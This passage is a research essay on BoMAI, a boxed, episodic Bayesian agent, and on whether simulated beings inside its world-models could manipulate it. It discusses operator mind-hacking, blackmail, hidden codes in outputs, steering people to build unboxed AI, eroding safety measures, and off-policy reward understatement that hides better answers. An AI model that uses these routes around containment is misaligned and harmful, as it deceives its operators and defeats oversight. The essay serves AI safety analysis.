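# Does running an AI in sealed episodes remove the incentive of simulated agents to manipulate it?

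## The boxed agent, its hypotheses and the beings they may simulate

An ideal Bayesian agent predicts its surroundings by assigning probabilities to a list of hypotheses and revising those probabilities as evidence arrives. In the most general version of this idea, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, the list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Some of these programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. If the agent relies on such a program's predictions, the beings inside it may have a reason to bias them to influence what the agent does.

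Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a design for an agent of this Bayesian kind. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed sealing the agent's computer in a room with a human operator and having the agent care only about the reward it receives before the door opens. They were addressing a different danger, which is that a very capable agent that maximises reward would, by default, have reason to take control of the outside world to control its own reward. BoMAI exists only as mathematics. Running it would mean simulating the entire world alongside a great many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable", though they hope that designers can carry its safety features over to practical systems. They specified it in enough detail, from the starting probabilities to the walls of the room, that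 we can use it to examine what simulated beings could achieve.

### World-models and how evidence sorts them

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner. It takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and looks for actions that bring more reward. To choose well, it has to predict what each action would bring. A *world-model* is one complete hypothesis about this, written as a program. The program takes as input everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, and it outputs a probability for each possible observation and reward. One world-model might predict that the operator gives a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. Another might track every particle in the room and derive the operator's next keystroke from physics. Both are world-models because the definition specifies only the program's inputs and outputs and doesn't restrict what it computes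 in between.

Before it sees any evidence, the agent needs a starting probability for every program. The *universal prior* supplies one by favouring simplicity. In its usual form, which Mark Xu describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a program *n* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Running time does not affect the weight, so a short program can count as simple even if it simulates billions of years of history.

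Bayes' rule then tells the agent how to revise the weights. For a world-model ν and a history *h* of observations and rewards, the revised weight is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × P(h | ν) ÷ Σ w(ν′) × P(h | ν′)

where P(h | ν) is the probability that ν gave to the history, given the actions the agent took, and the sum runs over every world-model on the list. In words: multiply each hypothesis's starting weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.

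To illustrate the rule, suppose a predictor has only three hypotheses about a stream of binary digits, and the stream begins 0101. The program lengths in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Starting weight | Probability it gave to 0101 | Product | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit is a fair coin toss | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 4/512 | 19% |
| 0 and 1 alternate forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 16/512 | 76% |
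| 0 and 1 alternate for four digits, then only 1s follow | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 | 5% |

The coin hypothesis starts with 79% of the total weight because its program is the shortest. After four digits, the alternating hypothesis has the most weight. Averaging over all three hypotheses, the predictor now puts the probability that the next digit is 0 at 6/7, or about 86%.

The program that switches to 1s after the fourth digit is improbable only because of its lower prior weight. It predicted all four digits exactly as well as the program that alternates forever, so the odds are still 16 to 1 in favor of the alternating program, as they were in the prior. The fifth digit will be the first evidence to separate them. Until two programs' predictions differ, the data can't be used to distinguish one that will go on predicting well from one that is about to stop.

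BoMAI applies this procedure to world-models. Its list contains every world-model that some Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. The list has to be that long because all the results that Cohen and colleagues prove about the agent's performance assume that the list includes a true description of its environment. The prior is a variant of the universal prior. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) sets out the fuller version of the design, in which the prior gives more weight to machines with simpler instructions and also penalises world-models for the memory they use during an episode.

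### How BoMAI chooses what to write

BoMAI runs in *episodes*, each with a fixed number of steps. At the start of an episode, the agent finds the most probable world-model given everything it has observed so far. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori model, and this report calls it the *leading hypothesis*. The agent then follows the plan that would earn the highest expected total reward over that episode if the leading hypothesis were true. It ignores rewards in later episodes, which is the *myopia* in its name.

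BoMAI plans with only its most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. In the example of the binary digits, a predictor that averages would give the next 0 a probability of 86%, while one that works as BoMAI does would use only the alternating program and treat the 0 as certain. So the most probable world-model has complete control over the agent's plan for the episode, even if another is almost as probable.

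Experience also tests only some of the leading hypothesis's predictions. To choose between two messages, BoMAI needs a prediction about each, but it sends only one. The operator's reply tests the prediction about the message BoMAI sent (an *on-policy* prediction) but not the prediction about the message it held back (an *off-policy* prediction). A world-model can therefore have been right in every prediction tested so far and still be badly wrong about actions the agent has never tried.

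An agent that always followed its leading hypothesis might never find out about better options, so a *human mentor* chooses the actions in some episodes. The mentor supplies BoMAI's side of the exchange, and a different person, the operator, reads it, answers and gives the reward. Before each episode, BoMAI estimates how much its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor acts would be likely to shift if the mentor took over. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to this estimate, up to a maximum of 1. All the hypotheses on the list contribute to the estimate, even those ranked far below the leading one.

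BoMAI relies on a mentor to explore rather than experimenting for itself. Michael Cohen explained why in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post on the design. He wrote that the cleverer exploration rules he had considered would be unsafe, because an insatiably curious agent would have to try killing everyone just to check whether that raised its reward. Relying on a mentor avoids this, and the agent needs the mentor less over time. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a mentor-led episode falls towards zero. They also prove that BoMAI's reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would have earned. They expect it to go far beyond that, but offer this as speculation.

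### The sealed room

At each step, BoMAI's action is to display a text of limited length on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply, also of limited length, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes only the reply and the reward. For simple tasks, an automatic scorer could do the operator's job. A person is necessary for tasks like producing a good argument or a promising research plan, which nobody knows how to score with a program. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the person is not there as a safety measure.

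The room has a single door, and no information should get out while it is shut. To leave, an operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI then receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button. An operator chooses when to start the next episode, and the door then locks again. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs an operating system that engineers have mathematically proven correct.

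The two BoMAI papers include a sketch of how to build such a room. The operator works inside a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete shell, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete shell with a Faraday cage to stop radio waves. The computer sits in the wall of the inner shell, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, as it would if the glass broke, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues say a nation or a large company could afford to build it, and they argue that such a room could keep the information escaping during an episode below a chosen number of bits. These protections apply only until the door opens, when the operator leaves remembering whatever was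 on the screen.

### Why the agent itself has nothing to gain outside

The case for the design rests on a short argument, which both papers present in four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode and for no other purpose.
2. Those actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and the operator's leaving ends the episode.
3. By that time BoMAI has already received every reward the episode will give.
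4. Changing the outside world in any particular way is therefore no use to BoMAI as a means to the reward it is maximising.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position "unambitious". They support the argument with a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. During an episode, each action influences the state of the room, because the operator reads the text, and the state of the room determines the next observation and reward. Arrows connect the outside world to the room only between episodes, when an operator can go out and come back. Any route from an action in episode 5 through the outside world therefore returns to the room in episode 6 at the earliest, and BoMAI did not count the rewards of episode 6 when it chose that action.

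The argument doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that this world exists without observing it directly. But the agent would have no use for the knowledge. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and at step 4 BoMAI could write something so alarming that the operator would rush out to follow its instructions. The agent would forfeit the reward for the remaining steps, and whatever the operator then accomplished would come too late to make up for the loss.

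The same incentive can work against the operator. Wei Dai, one of the most active critics in the forum discussion, imagined someone in the room describing their symptoms and asking whether they needed emergency treatment. Even if they did, BoMAI would do better by answering no, because a yes would send the person out of the door and reduce the remaining rewards to zero. The example counts against the agent's helpfulness, but it also confirms that BoMAI's incentives concern what happens before the door opens, even when something far more important is at stake outside.

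BoMAI's direct ancestor is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2005. AIXI also weighs every computable hypothesis, but it isn't confined to a box, and the reward it counts isn't limited to an episode. Cohen and colleagues explain that one of its hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so evidence will tend to favour it, and AIXI's best plan will then be to secure the right keypress permanently. If there is a way to take over the world, remove anyone who might interfere and collect maximum reward ever after, AIXI would find it and carry it out. Steve Omohundro had argued more generally in 2008 that agents with almost any goal are likely to seek power, because power helps with most goals. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception.

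AIXI becomes dangerous as its beliefs become accurate, whereas BoMAI becomes safer, because it has to learn that events outside the room cannot help it before it will act accordingly. BoMAI plans using its leading hypothesis, which may differ from the real room that the causal diagram describes. Cohen and colleagues describe a world-model in which reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator enters. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this world-model fits the evidence perfectly. But an agent that planned with it might have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that later altered the stored number. Their remedy is the memory penalty in the prior, and they prove a theorem about its long-run effect. They also conclude, informally, that a causal diagram with reassuring properties does not by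 itself guarantee reassuring behaviour.

The four steps are also limited because they address what BoMAI has reason to aim at but leave open what its words may bring about. An operator who acts on an answer changes the outside world, and Cohen accepted in the forum discussion that such side effects cannot be ruled out, since they are the only reason to build BoMAI. He claimed that nothing optimises these effects, because BoMAI chooses its text for its effect on the episode's reward. He thought this made a catastrophe much less likely, because surprising outcomes tend to need some pressure towards them.

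### Beings inside the hypotheses

That last claim assumes that BoMAI's own search for reward is the only optimisation. The assumption is less safe than it looks, because a world-model is allowed to contain simulated agents.

BoMAI predicts what a person in a room will type. Xu considers nearly the same problem and describes four kinds of program that could solve it. The most obvious kind simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. A second simulates the whole Earth and looks up what that person types, and a third simulates the universe from its origin to the right moment. The fourth simulates some other universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in the inhabitants' simulation. It is hard to say which program is shortest. The early universe may be easier to describe than the present-day Earth, so the larger simulation could have the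 shorter program, although the instructions for picking out one person's typing would add considerably to its length. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, the fourth kind of program could be shorter still.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had built an argument on this possibility in a blog post that *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* dates to 2016. Very short programs can specify universes with simple, regular laws; Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. If such a universe is hospitable and runs for long enough, intelligent life will probably appear somewhere in it and spread. Its inhabitants may in time work out their own physics and see that it is simple. They could then reason that their universe is among the hypotheses of anyone who predicts with a universal prior, and that some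 feature of it may be serving as the output. They could look for the features most likely to be used this way and take control of them. At first they would have reason to make the output match what the distant predictor observes, because accuracy raises the probability of their universe as a hypothesis. Later, when an important decision depended on the prediction, they could change the output to favor the result they preferred. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the world of the beings who hope to influence the prediction Adversaria.

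Goal-directed beings that arise in this way inside a world-model are called *simulated consequentialists*, where a consequentialist is an agent that acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. A world-model whose predictions they have shaped for their own ends is a *malign hypothesis*. Xu points out that the programmer of a universe containing such beings would not have to write "predict well, then deceive" into its laws, because the inhabitants could arrive at that strategy by themselves. By contrast, the third program in the example of the binary digits needed extra bits to specify when it would switch.

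People disagree about whether such beings would hold much weight among the hypotheses, but it was clear early on that they bear on BoMAI. Wei Dai objected in the forum discussion that the most probable world-model might be a simulated alien intelligence that predicts the room accurately, instead of a straightforward simulation of the room. Cohen, who had promised prizes for useful comments, paid $120 for this one, the largest of the eight he awarded. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked how the agent would avoid running simulations that contained a great deal of suffering. Cohen replied that it would not and that someone would have to add such a feature, so the original design does not keep minds out of the world-models.

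If a malign hypothesis did come to lead, BoMAI would still be myopic. It would look for the text with the highest expected reward before the door opens and have no stake in anything that happened afterwards. But its expectations would come from beings who might have such a stake. The first of the four steps is about what BoMAI maximises, and it doesn't limit what anyone simulated inside a world-model may want. The next two are facts about timing, which give an agent no reason to look past the door if it cares only about the episode's reward. A being that wants something else from the outside world might be willing to wait for the door to open. The four-step argument is about the agent's goals, which leaves open whether it also covers beings with different goals.

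## Finding what simulated beings could gain: the operator and the outputs that leave the room

We can check whether the four-step argument covers simulated consequentialists by going through it again with them in BoMAI's place. Suppose the leading hypothesis is a simulated universe and beings in it control the predictions BoMAI plans with. Suppose also that they care about something in our world, such as how people here will use their computers a century from now. We are asking only what these beings could gain if such a hypothesis led, not whether one ever would.

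### The four steps with a different goal

The first step, that BoMAI acts only for the current episode's reward, still describes how BoMAI selects its text, but the simulated beings don't have to follow that rule. They arose through whatever process produces life in their universe, and nobody gave them the operator's rewards as a goal. They have to consider reward to some extent, because BoMAI would pass over a text it expected to earn nothing. But they use reward to get a text onto the screen, and what they want from that text may come much later.

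The second step, that nothing gets out before the operator leaves, also holds for the simulated beings. They can reach our world only through the text on the screen, and only the operator can read it while the door is shut. But the delay that makes the outside world worthless to BoMAI hardly matters to them, because the door will eventually open, and starting a few hours late makes very little difference to a plan that concerns the next century.

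The last two steps, about rewards already settled when the door opens, matter only to someone collecting those rewards. So the argument fails at its first step, and the later steps don't repair it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He suggested that Michael Cohen was thinking of how a world-model could give BoMAI bad incentives, whereas he was imagining a world-model that had malicious goals itself and was manipulating BoMAI. Cohen described the same motive as this section does, which is to get BoMAI to take actions with particular effects outside the room. Cohen thought that an assumption in the safety proof excluded world-models that did this. His claim is about which hypotheses can lead, and it doesn't change the four-step argument.

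### What crosses the door

Any gain for the simulated beings has to come through the operator. According to Cohen and colleagues (2021), BoMAI can affect the outside world only by getting the operator to act as its agent, knowingly or unknowingly, after leaving the room. This could serve the beings in two ways. The text may have changed what the operator believes or wants, which could matter even if nobody uses the answer. The operator may also take an answer, a design or a research proposal out of the room, and other people could later act on it even if the operator's own beliefs and wants haven't changed.

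The output channel is wide because BoMAI's reward controls little of what goes through it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and that correctness matters only to the extent that the operator can recognise it. Paul Christiano made the same complaint in the forum discussion, saying that the system would produce answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. Anything the operator cannot judge before the door opens has no effect on the reward. Two proposals that look equally promising in the room earn BoMAI the same reward, even if their effects ten years later would be very different. BoMAI is formally defined to break such ties arbitrarily.

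In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen gave an example of how he would use the system. He would send an eminent cancer researcher into the room to ask for a research proposal, and the researcher would then leave and test it. The proposal might be worthless, however plausible it had seemed, but the researcher could go back in having learned something about an approach that failed. Cohen thought a correct idea would probably appear after enough repetitions, because BoMAI would have to seem plausible to an increasingly well-trained judge.

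Suppose 1,000 proposals would each earn full reward from this researcher. Of these, 50 would lead to a treatment that works, and one of those 50 would also cause a change years later that the simulated beings want.

| | Chance that the proposal leads to a working treatment | Chance that it is the one the beings want |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI picks among the 1,000 at random | 5% | 0.1% |
| The beings decide which of the 1,000 BoMAI expects to score best | 100% | 100% |

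The two cases look identical inside the room, because a convincing proposal earns full reward in both. The case with the beings looks better from outside, because the treatment works at the first attempt. Cohen's procedure of testing and returning would catch a worthless proposal, since the researcher is checking whether the treatment works, but it would miss the further change unless somebody knew to look for it. Picking one option out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the beings have about 10 bits of influence here without reducing BoMAI's reward.

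Simulated beings could gain far more from a more consequential question. Cohen said he would also naturally ask BoMAI how to make a safe unbounded AGI, a general intelligence that does not need the box, and then ask in the next episode why that design would fail. If people built a machine to a design that the beings had shaped, it would run outside the room and would not have to wait for the door to open or persuade an operator.

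The follow-up question is meant as a check, and it would be a reasonable one if the world-model were honest. BoMAI is rewarded in the second episode for a convincing criticism, so it has no incentive to defend the design it wrote earlier. But Wei Dai pointed out that the criticism would also be optimised to sound good, so the operator would have to ask for a reply to it, then a reply to that reply, and would end up searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand. Cohen agreed that the tree is exponential but expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning as they went. Dai answered that there might be many bad arguments that people find convincing, and that the exercise might just explore those.

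A malign hypothesis weakens the check further. BoMAI is useful as its own critic because it is indifferent to what happens in other episodes, but the simulated beings are not. If the same hypothesis leads in both episodes, the beings who shaped the design also shape the criticism of it. They could steer BoMAI towards objections that are easy to answer, or towards real faults in designs they would prefer people not to build.

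Outputs can also contain more than their readers notice. One commenter worried that a system which could write long outputs might include a secret code that would later make copies of the system in the wild. Cohen replied that he saw no connection between that and BoMAI's rule of maximising the current episode's reward. He was right about BoMAI, since copies made after the episode would add nothing to its reward. But his reply relies on the first step of the argument, and the objection still applies to beings who would have a use for the copies. The same commenter thought that a system limited to simple outputs would be mostly useless.

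An output channel remains even without a person in the room. Cohen described a task in which an automatic system would read BoMAI's text as a sequence of amino acids, make the protein, measure some feature of it and set the reward accordingly. Nobody would need to be persuaded, but the episode would end with a protein in the room, and Cohen remarked that the example "invites renewed focus on the impermeability of the box".

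### Persuading the operator

The operator's mind is the other channel, and Dai raised it in his first comment on the design. He expected BoMAI to hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if there were a way to do so. Cohen accepted that there was no guarantee about what would happen to the operator. At that stage he called the agent "benign", by which he meant only that it had no instrumental goals outside the room. Dai thought the word was too strong, and Cohen later used "unambitious" in the title instead, explaining that this was the property he had formally shown.

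Another commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that the safety came from mind-hacking. On this view, a reward-maximiser takes the easiest route to full reward, so an agent that can get there by hacking its operator will never attempt anything harder, such as breaking out of the box. But it also won't solve any problem harder than hacking the operator. Cohen disagreed, attributing the safety to the secure box and the resulting lack of outside goals. He also expected hacking the operator to be quite hard compared with other tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he said, people could adjust the setup until it was hard, because such a mistake would not be an existential risk.

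Neither account of BoMAI's safety covers simulated beings. Once BoMAI has full reward, it has no reason to look for anything else. But simulated beings who want to change the outside world are no closer to doing so when the operator enters a reward of 1. An operator who has lost all judgement about the reward would give them a starting point for making that change.

Cohen asked Dai how likely he thought it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way to get reward. Dai said it depended on the number of exchanges in an episode and the length of each answer, and put the probability above 0.9 if both were large enough. He was less worried about literal hypnosis than about two subtler possibilities. BoMAI might persuade the operator of a worldview that implied they should be very generous to it, or it might give a series of answers that felt extremely insightful and left the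 operator wanting more. In either case, the operator might later want to spread these ideas, even though BoMAI had not aimed for that.

The estimate of 0.9 is one person's judgement, with no experiment or calculation behind it. It assumes long episodes and long answers, and it concerns what would maximise reward, not what would cause a catastrophe. Cohen thought it plausible that BoMAI would face pressure to make the operator "devoted" to it in some sense, but he disputed that this would lead to disaster. His first reason was that most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world or cause an extinction, and BoMAI has no incentive to teach the operator how. His second was his general defence of the design, that nothing optimises its effects outside the room.

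Dai replied that he was worried about bad but extremely persuasive ideas spreading from the operator and permanently reducing what humanity achieves, rather than about the operator taking over the world. He thought that a good long-term future might depend on people, or whoever comes after them, correctly solving certain moral and philosophical problems, and that the wrong ideas could prevent this. Cohen restated the worry as a virulent idea leaving enough powerful people committed to absurd values that the future is not even satisfactory. He suggested that history might help in judging how surprising that would be. He did not think Christianity qualified as an example, because it was neither virulent enough nor sufficiently incompatible with a good outcome.

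They also disagreed about learning from mistakes. Cohen proposed that if an operator came out hypnotised, people could change the setup and try again, for instance by adding a second operator to watch the first. Dai thought that trying again made things worse. If mind-hacking takes many forms, some of them catastrophic, a team that blocks each form and restarts may meet a great many of them, while a team that abandons the design after the first incident meets only one. For illustration, if each new form had a 1 in 20 chance of being catastrophic, one incident would carry a 5% risk and ten would carry about 40%. Cohen said this didn't seem right to him, given that nothing was pushing the mind-hacking towards catastrophe, and the discussion ended there.

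### When the side effects are the aim

Both of Cohen's reasons depend on nobody wanting the outside effect, but if a malign hypothesis leads, the simulated beings do want it. They would have an incentive to give the operator whatever skills or contacts their plan required, as long as this could pass for part of a good answer. The general point about optimisation then counts against him, because if surprising outcomes tend to happen under optimisation pressure, we should expect one when the beings who shape the predictions are selecting for it.

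Cohen wrote under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that he and Dai agreed that a superintelligence that set out to spread a ruinous idea would probably succeed. They disagreed about how likely this was to happen by accident, when a superintelligence was only trying to make a person in a closed box love it. If the leading hypothesis is malign, the harm would be deliberate. Dai described such a case, in which a simulated alien intelligence would at some point cause BoMAI to output something that would hack the operator's mind, and would then take over our universe.

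Dai's estimate of 0.9 has an implication here that he did not spell out. If persuasion is the best route to reward, BoMAI will write persuasive text whether or not anyone is manipulating it. Probably more than one view of the world would make an operator generous, and BoMAI's objective doesn't distinguish between views that earn the same reward. The simulated beings could therefore choose which of these views the operator believes on leaving the room, without turning BoMAI away from its ordinary behaviour.

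Dai observed that beings in a computationally poorer universe would have to do the equivalent of our physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience to predict ours well enough. They would have to do some of that work anyway, because their hypothesis can lead only if it predicts what the operator types, and beings who can do that already know a great deal about what moves the operator. Predicting what happens after the door opens is harder. Hypotheses are tested only against what operators type and the rewards they give, so the beings' picture of the wider world would be much less tested. They might be good at changing one person's mind but poor at foreseeing what that person would cause. This makes a precise plan for the next century less likely to work, but it is little protection against cruder aims, such as getting people to build a particular machine.

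### Blackmail

A threat would be a more direct way to use the operator. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than faulty answers. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it high reward. Since BoMAI does not care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards.

They don't find this extremely dangerous, for two reasons. BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so an operator who hears a threat can defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing. The episode's text would then have no effect outside, so BoMAI could hardly make the threat credible. They also think an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make, so even an agent that resorted to blackmail would likely choose something smaller.

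The first reason holds against open threats, including those from simulated beings, since the operator is their only agent outside too. It is weaker when the operator serves them without realizing it, which Cohen and colleagues allow for when they write that he might act "knowingly or unknowingly". Doing nothing is safe only if the operator does it without exception, which means throwing away the answer he came for. A threat would warn him to do so, but the cancer researcher with a promising proposal has no such warning and good reason to act on it. Beings who wanted something from the outside world would therefore do better to help the operator than to threaten him, and blackmail is probably the smallest danger they pose.

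### From one episode to the next

The beings need not get everything they want from one episode. Between episodes the operator can leave, talk to people and come back, and whoever enters next may bring different beliefs and questions. BoMAI ignores its effects on later episodes because it counts only the current episode's rewards, but the beings could use those effects to get what they want. For example, a text in episode 5 might convince the operator that the most urgent thing to ask about in episode 6 is the design of a new AI, or that a particular colleague would be the best person to send in.

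BoMAI's text might also affect the precautions themselves. One commenter predicted that the system's owners would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run it continuously in the real world. Cohen answered that people who believed humanity would be wiped out without the measures would not give them up, and that running BoMAI did not add to any existing temptation. This is reasonable if BoMAI's text doesn't tend to make people more or less willing to keep the measures. But simulated beings who would benefit from the measures being removed would have a reason to favour texts that weakened people's belief in the danger.

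Cohen and colleagues present repetition as a strength of the design. They imagine that people discover a fault in a solution that had seemed convincing. Operators who now understand the problem better evaluate a new proposal, and in the next episode they ask for the best argument that it will fail. If BoMAI persuades them that the proposal is bad, they become even better at judging the next one. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of deception "not a dangerous failure mode", so they think people can tinker until the system works. They add that tinkering is not a solution to failures that threaten humanity's existence, and that the agent's lack of ambition makes it safe to experiment. Their case for trial and error therefore depends on that lack of ambition, which a malign hypothesis would remove, and the operators would then be learning partly from beings with an interest in what they learned.

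The beings would also be better able than BoMAI to carry out a plan across episodes. BoMAI makes a new plan for each episode, but a world-model is a single program that runs through all of them. In the construction that Cohen and colleagues use, it even has unlimited memory to work with between episodes. If it simulates a civilisation, that civilisation can go on existing while the room is empty, remember the text that went out in episode 5, and work out what to do in episode 6. Episodes limit how far ahead BoMAI plans, but they don't shorten the plans of beings inside a hypothesis that remains the leading one.

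### Trades between episodes

The forum commenter cousin_it asked whether BoMAI itself might find a way around the division into episodes. If it received a low reward at the beginning of episode 117, it might manipulate the outside world so that episode 117 happened many times, mostly with higher rewards. If it could not tell which of these runs it was in, it might then expect to do better. It might also notice that it and the agents of episodes 116 and 118 could each favour the others in the expectation that they would do the same, although none could influence an earlier one. Philosophers and AI researchers call this *acausal trade*, because the parties cooperate by reasoning about each other and need no causal contact. If it worked between episodes, a series of short-sighted agents could behave like a single agent with long-term goals.

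Cohen's short answer was that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, so it evaluates an action only by what the action would bring about and ignores benefits that depend on other agents' predictions of its choice. His fuller answer, about repeated episodes, was that in any world-model, episode 117 is just a certain stretch of actions going in and of observations and rewards coming out. No world-model contains an action that would make that stretch occur twice.

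Another commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objected that BoMAI, even if it cared only about the current run, might write something that led people to start other runs in which episode 117 ended with a high reward. Its aim would be to raise the probability that the current run was one of them. Cohen agreed that one could construct a world-model like this, in which the reward is whatever a randomly chosen copy of the agent receives. But someone would have to leave the room to start the copies, so he grouped it with the world-models in which somebody tampers with the computer's memory after the episode. He added that the evidence would rule it out if two copies ever received different observations or rewards.

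Erick Ball raised the related worry that a causal reasoner might have an incentive to create agents that reason in some other way. Dai answered that BoMAI could do this only by sending a message to the operator, who would have to leave the room to build such an agent, and by then the episode would be over. BoMAI could perhaps create one inside the operator's mind, but if it could do that, it might as well make the operator give it full reward.

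These are good answers about BoMAI. Cohen's appeal to causal reasoning follows from how BoMAI computes its plan, and Dai's reply applies the four-step argument to a new case. But neither restricts the beings in a world-model, who may reason in any way their universe allows. In Christiano's scenario, they begin by reasoning about a predictor they cannot observe, on the grounds that their universe is probably among its hypotheses. This is already close to the kind of thinking that BoMAI lacks. The beings would also have little need for trades between episodes. BoMAI would need something of the sort because it cares about different rewards in episodes 117 and 118, whereas the same civilisation could be present in both, with the same goals. A message that sends the operator out to build another agent comes too late to be useful to BoMAI, but it might be what the beings wanted.

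Cohen described this use of an operator when he criticised a different proposal, *AI Safety via Debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and the winner gets the reward. He pointed out that either debater, unless sealed in, would have an incentive to get a person to create another AI, which would take over the world, replace the judge and settle the debate in that debater's favour. Sealing the debaters in a room removes this incentive because the verdict comes before anyone can build anything, but it doesn't change the incentives of a being who doesn't care about the verdict.

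### An output that nobody uses

In one arrangement, the beings would have nothing to gain from our world. Suppose BoMAI spends an episode writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker, with nobody in the room, and the computer erases everything at the end, including the scores. The outside world would then be the same whatever BoMAI had written, so beings who wanted to change it would have no reason to prefer one text to another, however patient they were and however they reasoned. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about blackmail when they say that an operator who does nothing outside makes the episode's text irrelevant to the outside world. In this arrangement the seal protects people, and BoMAI's myopia doesn't help because the beings were never myopic.

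The arrangement is fragile because if people keep even the scores, they may use them to decide whether to trust the system with something more important. An episode run purely as a test has a later effect if its result persuades them to go on to a real task. The simulated beings would then have a reason to care about the test, although for the time being it would be a reason to perform well.

Nobody would pay for this arrangement, because, as Cohen conceded, BoMAI is useful only for its side effects. People would build BoMAI to get cancer treatments and research plans that change the world after the door opens, and the simulated beings would be interested in the same changes. The operators cannot keep all of the benefit and remove all of the influence, because both leave the room in the same text.

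Operators can still choose how much output to let through. Dai suggested limiting the number and length of the answers, and a one-word answer gives the simulated beings less opportunity to manipulate the operator than a long proposal does. How much less depends on the question. A yes or no about whether to release a new AI system is a single bit, but it could matter more than a hundred pages on something minor.

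A narrower channel might also make BoMAI a less attractive target. Dai argued that simulated beings would concentrate on worlds that were worth taking over and that they could take over through the channel, and Cohen said Dai was probably right. But Christiano doubted that they would have to be selective. He thought the returns from concentrating on any one world diminish so steeply that, on a simple model, we should expect the beings to try to predict essentially every universe. If so, they might still try to use a narrow channel, even though they would have less to gain from it.

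## Tracing how a hypothesis could steer the agent without losing credibility

BoMAI chooses the text on the screen using the replies and rewards that its leading hypothesis predicts. Simulated beings who want a particular text can therefore influence the choice only by making that text look more rewarding than the alternatives. They can overstate its reward or understate the rewards of the others, but these two methods differ greatly in how much credibility the hypothesis loses.

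If the simulated agents overstate the reward for the text they want, they make a false on-policy prediction. BoMAI sends the text, and the operator's response counts against their hypothesis. They could instead understate the reward for some other text. That prediction is false off-policy, so their hypothesis loses no credibility until someone tries that text.

Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen discussed this distinction under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Christiano argued that a bad world-model loses some likelihood whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's, so it can differ only finitely many times. Cohen replied that this is true of on-policy predictions, but off-policy predictions aren't tested. Christiano accepted this and added that a bogus model could still do harm if it agreed with the intended model about the actions BoMAI took but assigned lower rewards to the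 actions BoMAI didn't take.

### Hiding the better answer

Rohin Shah described a world-model that works in exactly this way. His comment was in the part of the discussion headed "Concerns with Assumption 2", which dealt with an assumption that Cohen and his co-authors later replaced. Shah's model follows three rules:

1. For any action the human mentor might take, predict the reward truthfully.
2. For the action the beings favour, also predict the reward truthfully.
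3. For every other action, predict a reward too low for BoMAI to choose it. Zero will do.

BoMAI will then choose the favoured action, as long as it is at least as good as the best thing the mentor might do.

Suppose an episode has a single step and the operator enters either 1 or 0. BoMAI can send text A, which would very probably earn a 1; text B, which the beings want; or the best text the mentor might write. The numbers are invented.

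| Text | True chance of a reward of 1 | Malign hypothesis's prediction | Who tests the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | Nobody |
| B, which the beings want | 0.80 | 0.80 | BoMAI, by sending B |
| The mentor's best | 0.60 | 0.60 | The mentor, in exploratory episodes |

With a true world-model, BoMAI would send A. When the malign hypothesis ranks highest, BoMAI sends B instead, and over many episodes the operator enters a 1 about 80% of the time, as the hypothesis predicted. BoMAI earns 0.15 less per episode on average than it would by sending A, but nothing that happens in the room reveals this, because BoMAI would have to send A to get the evidence.

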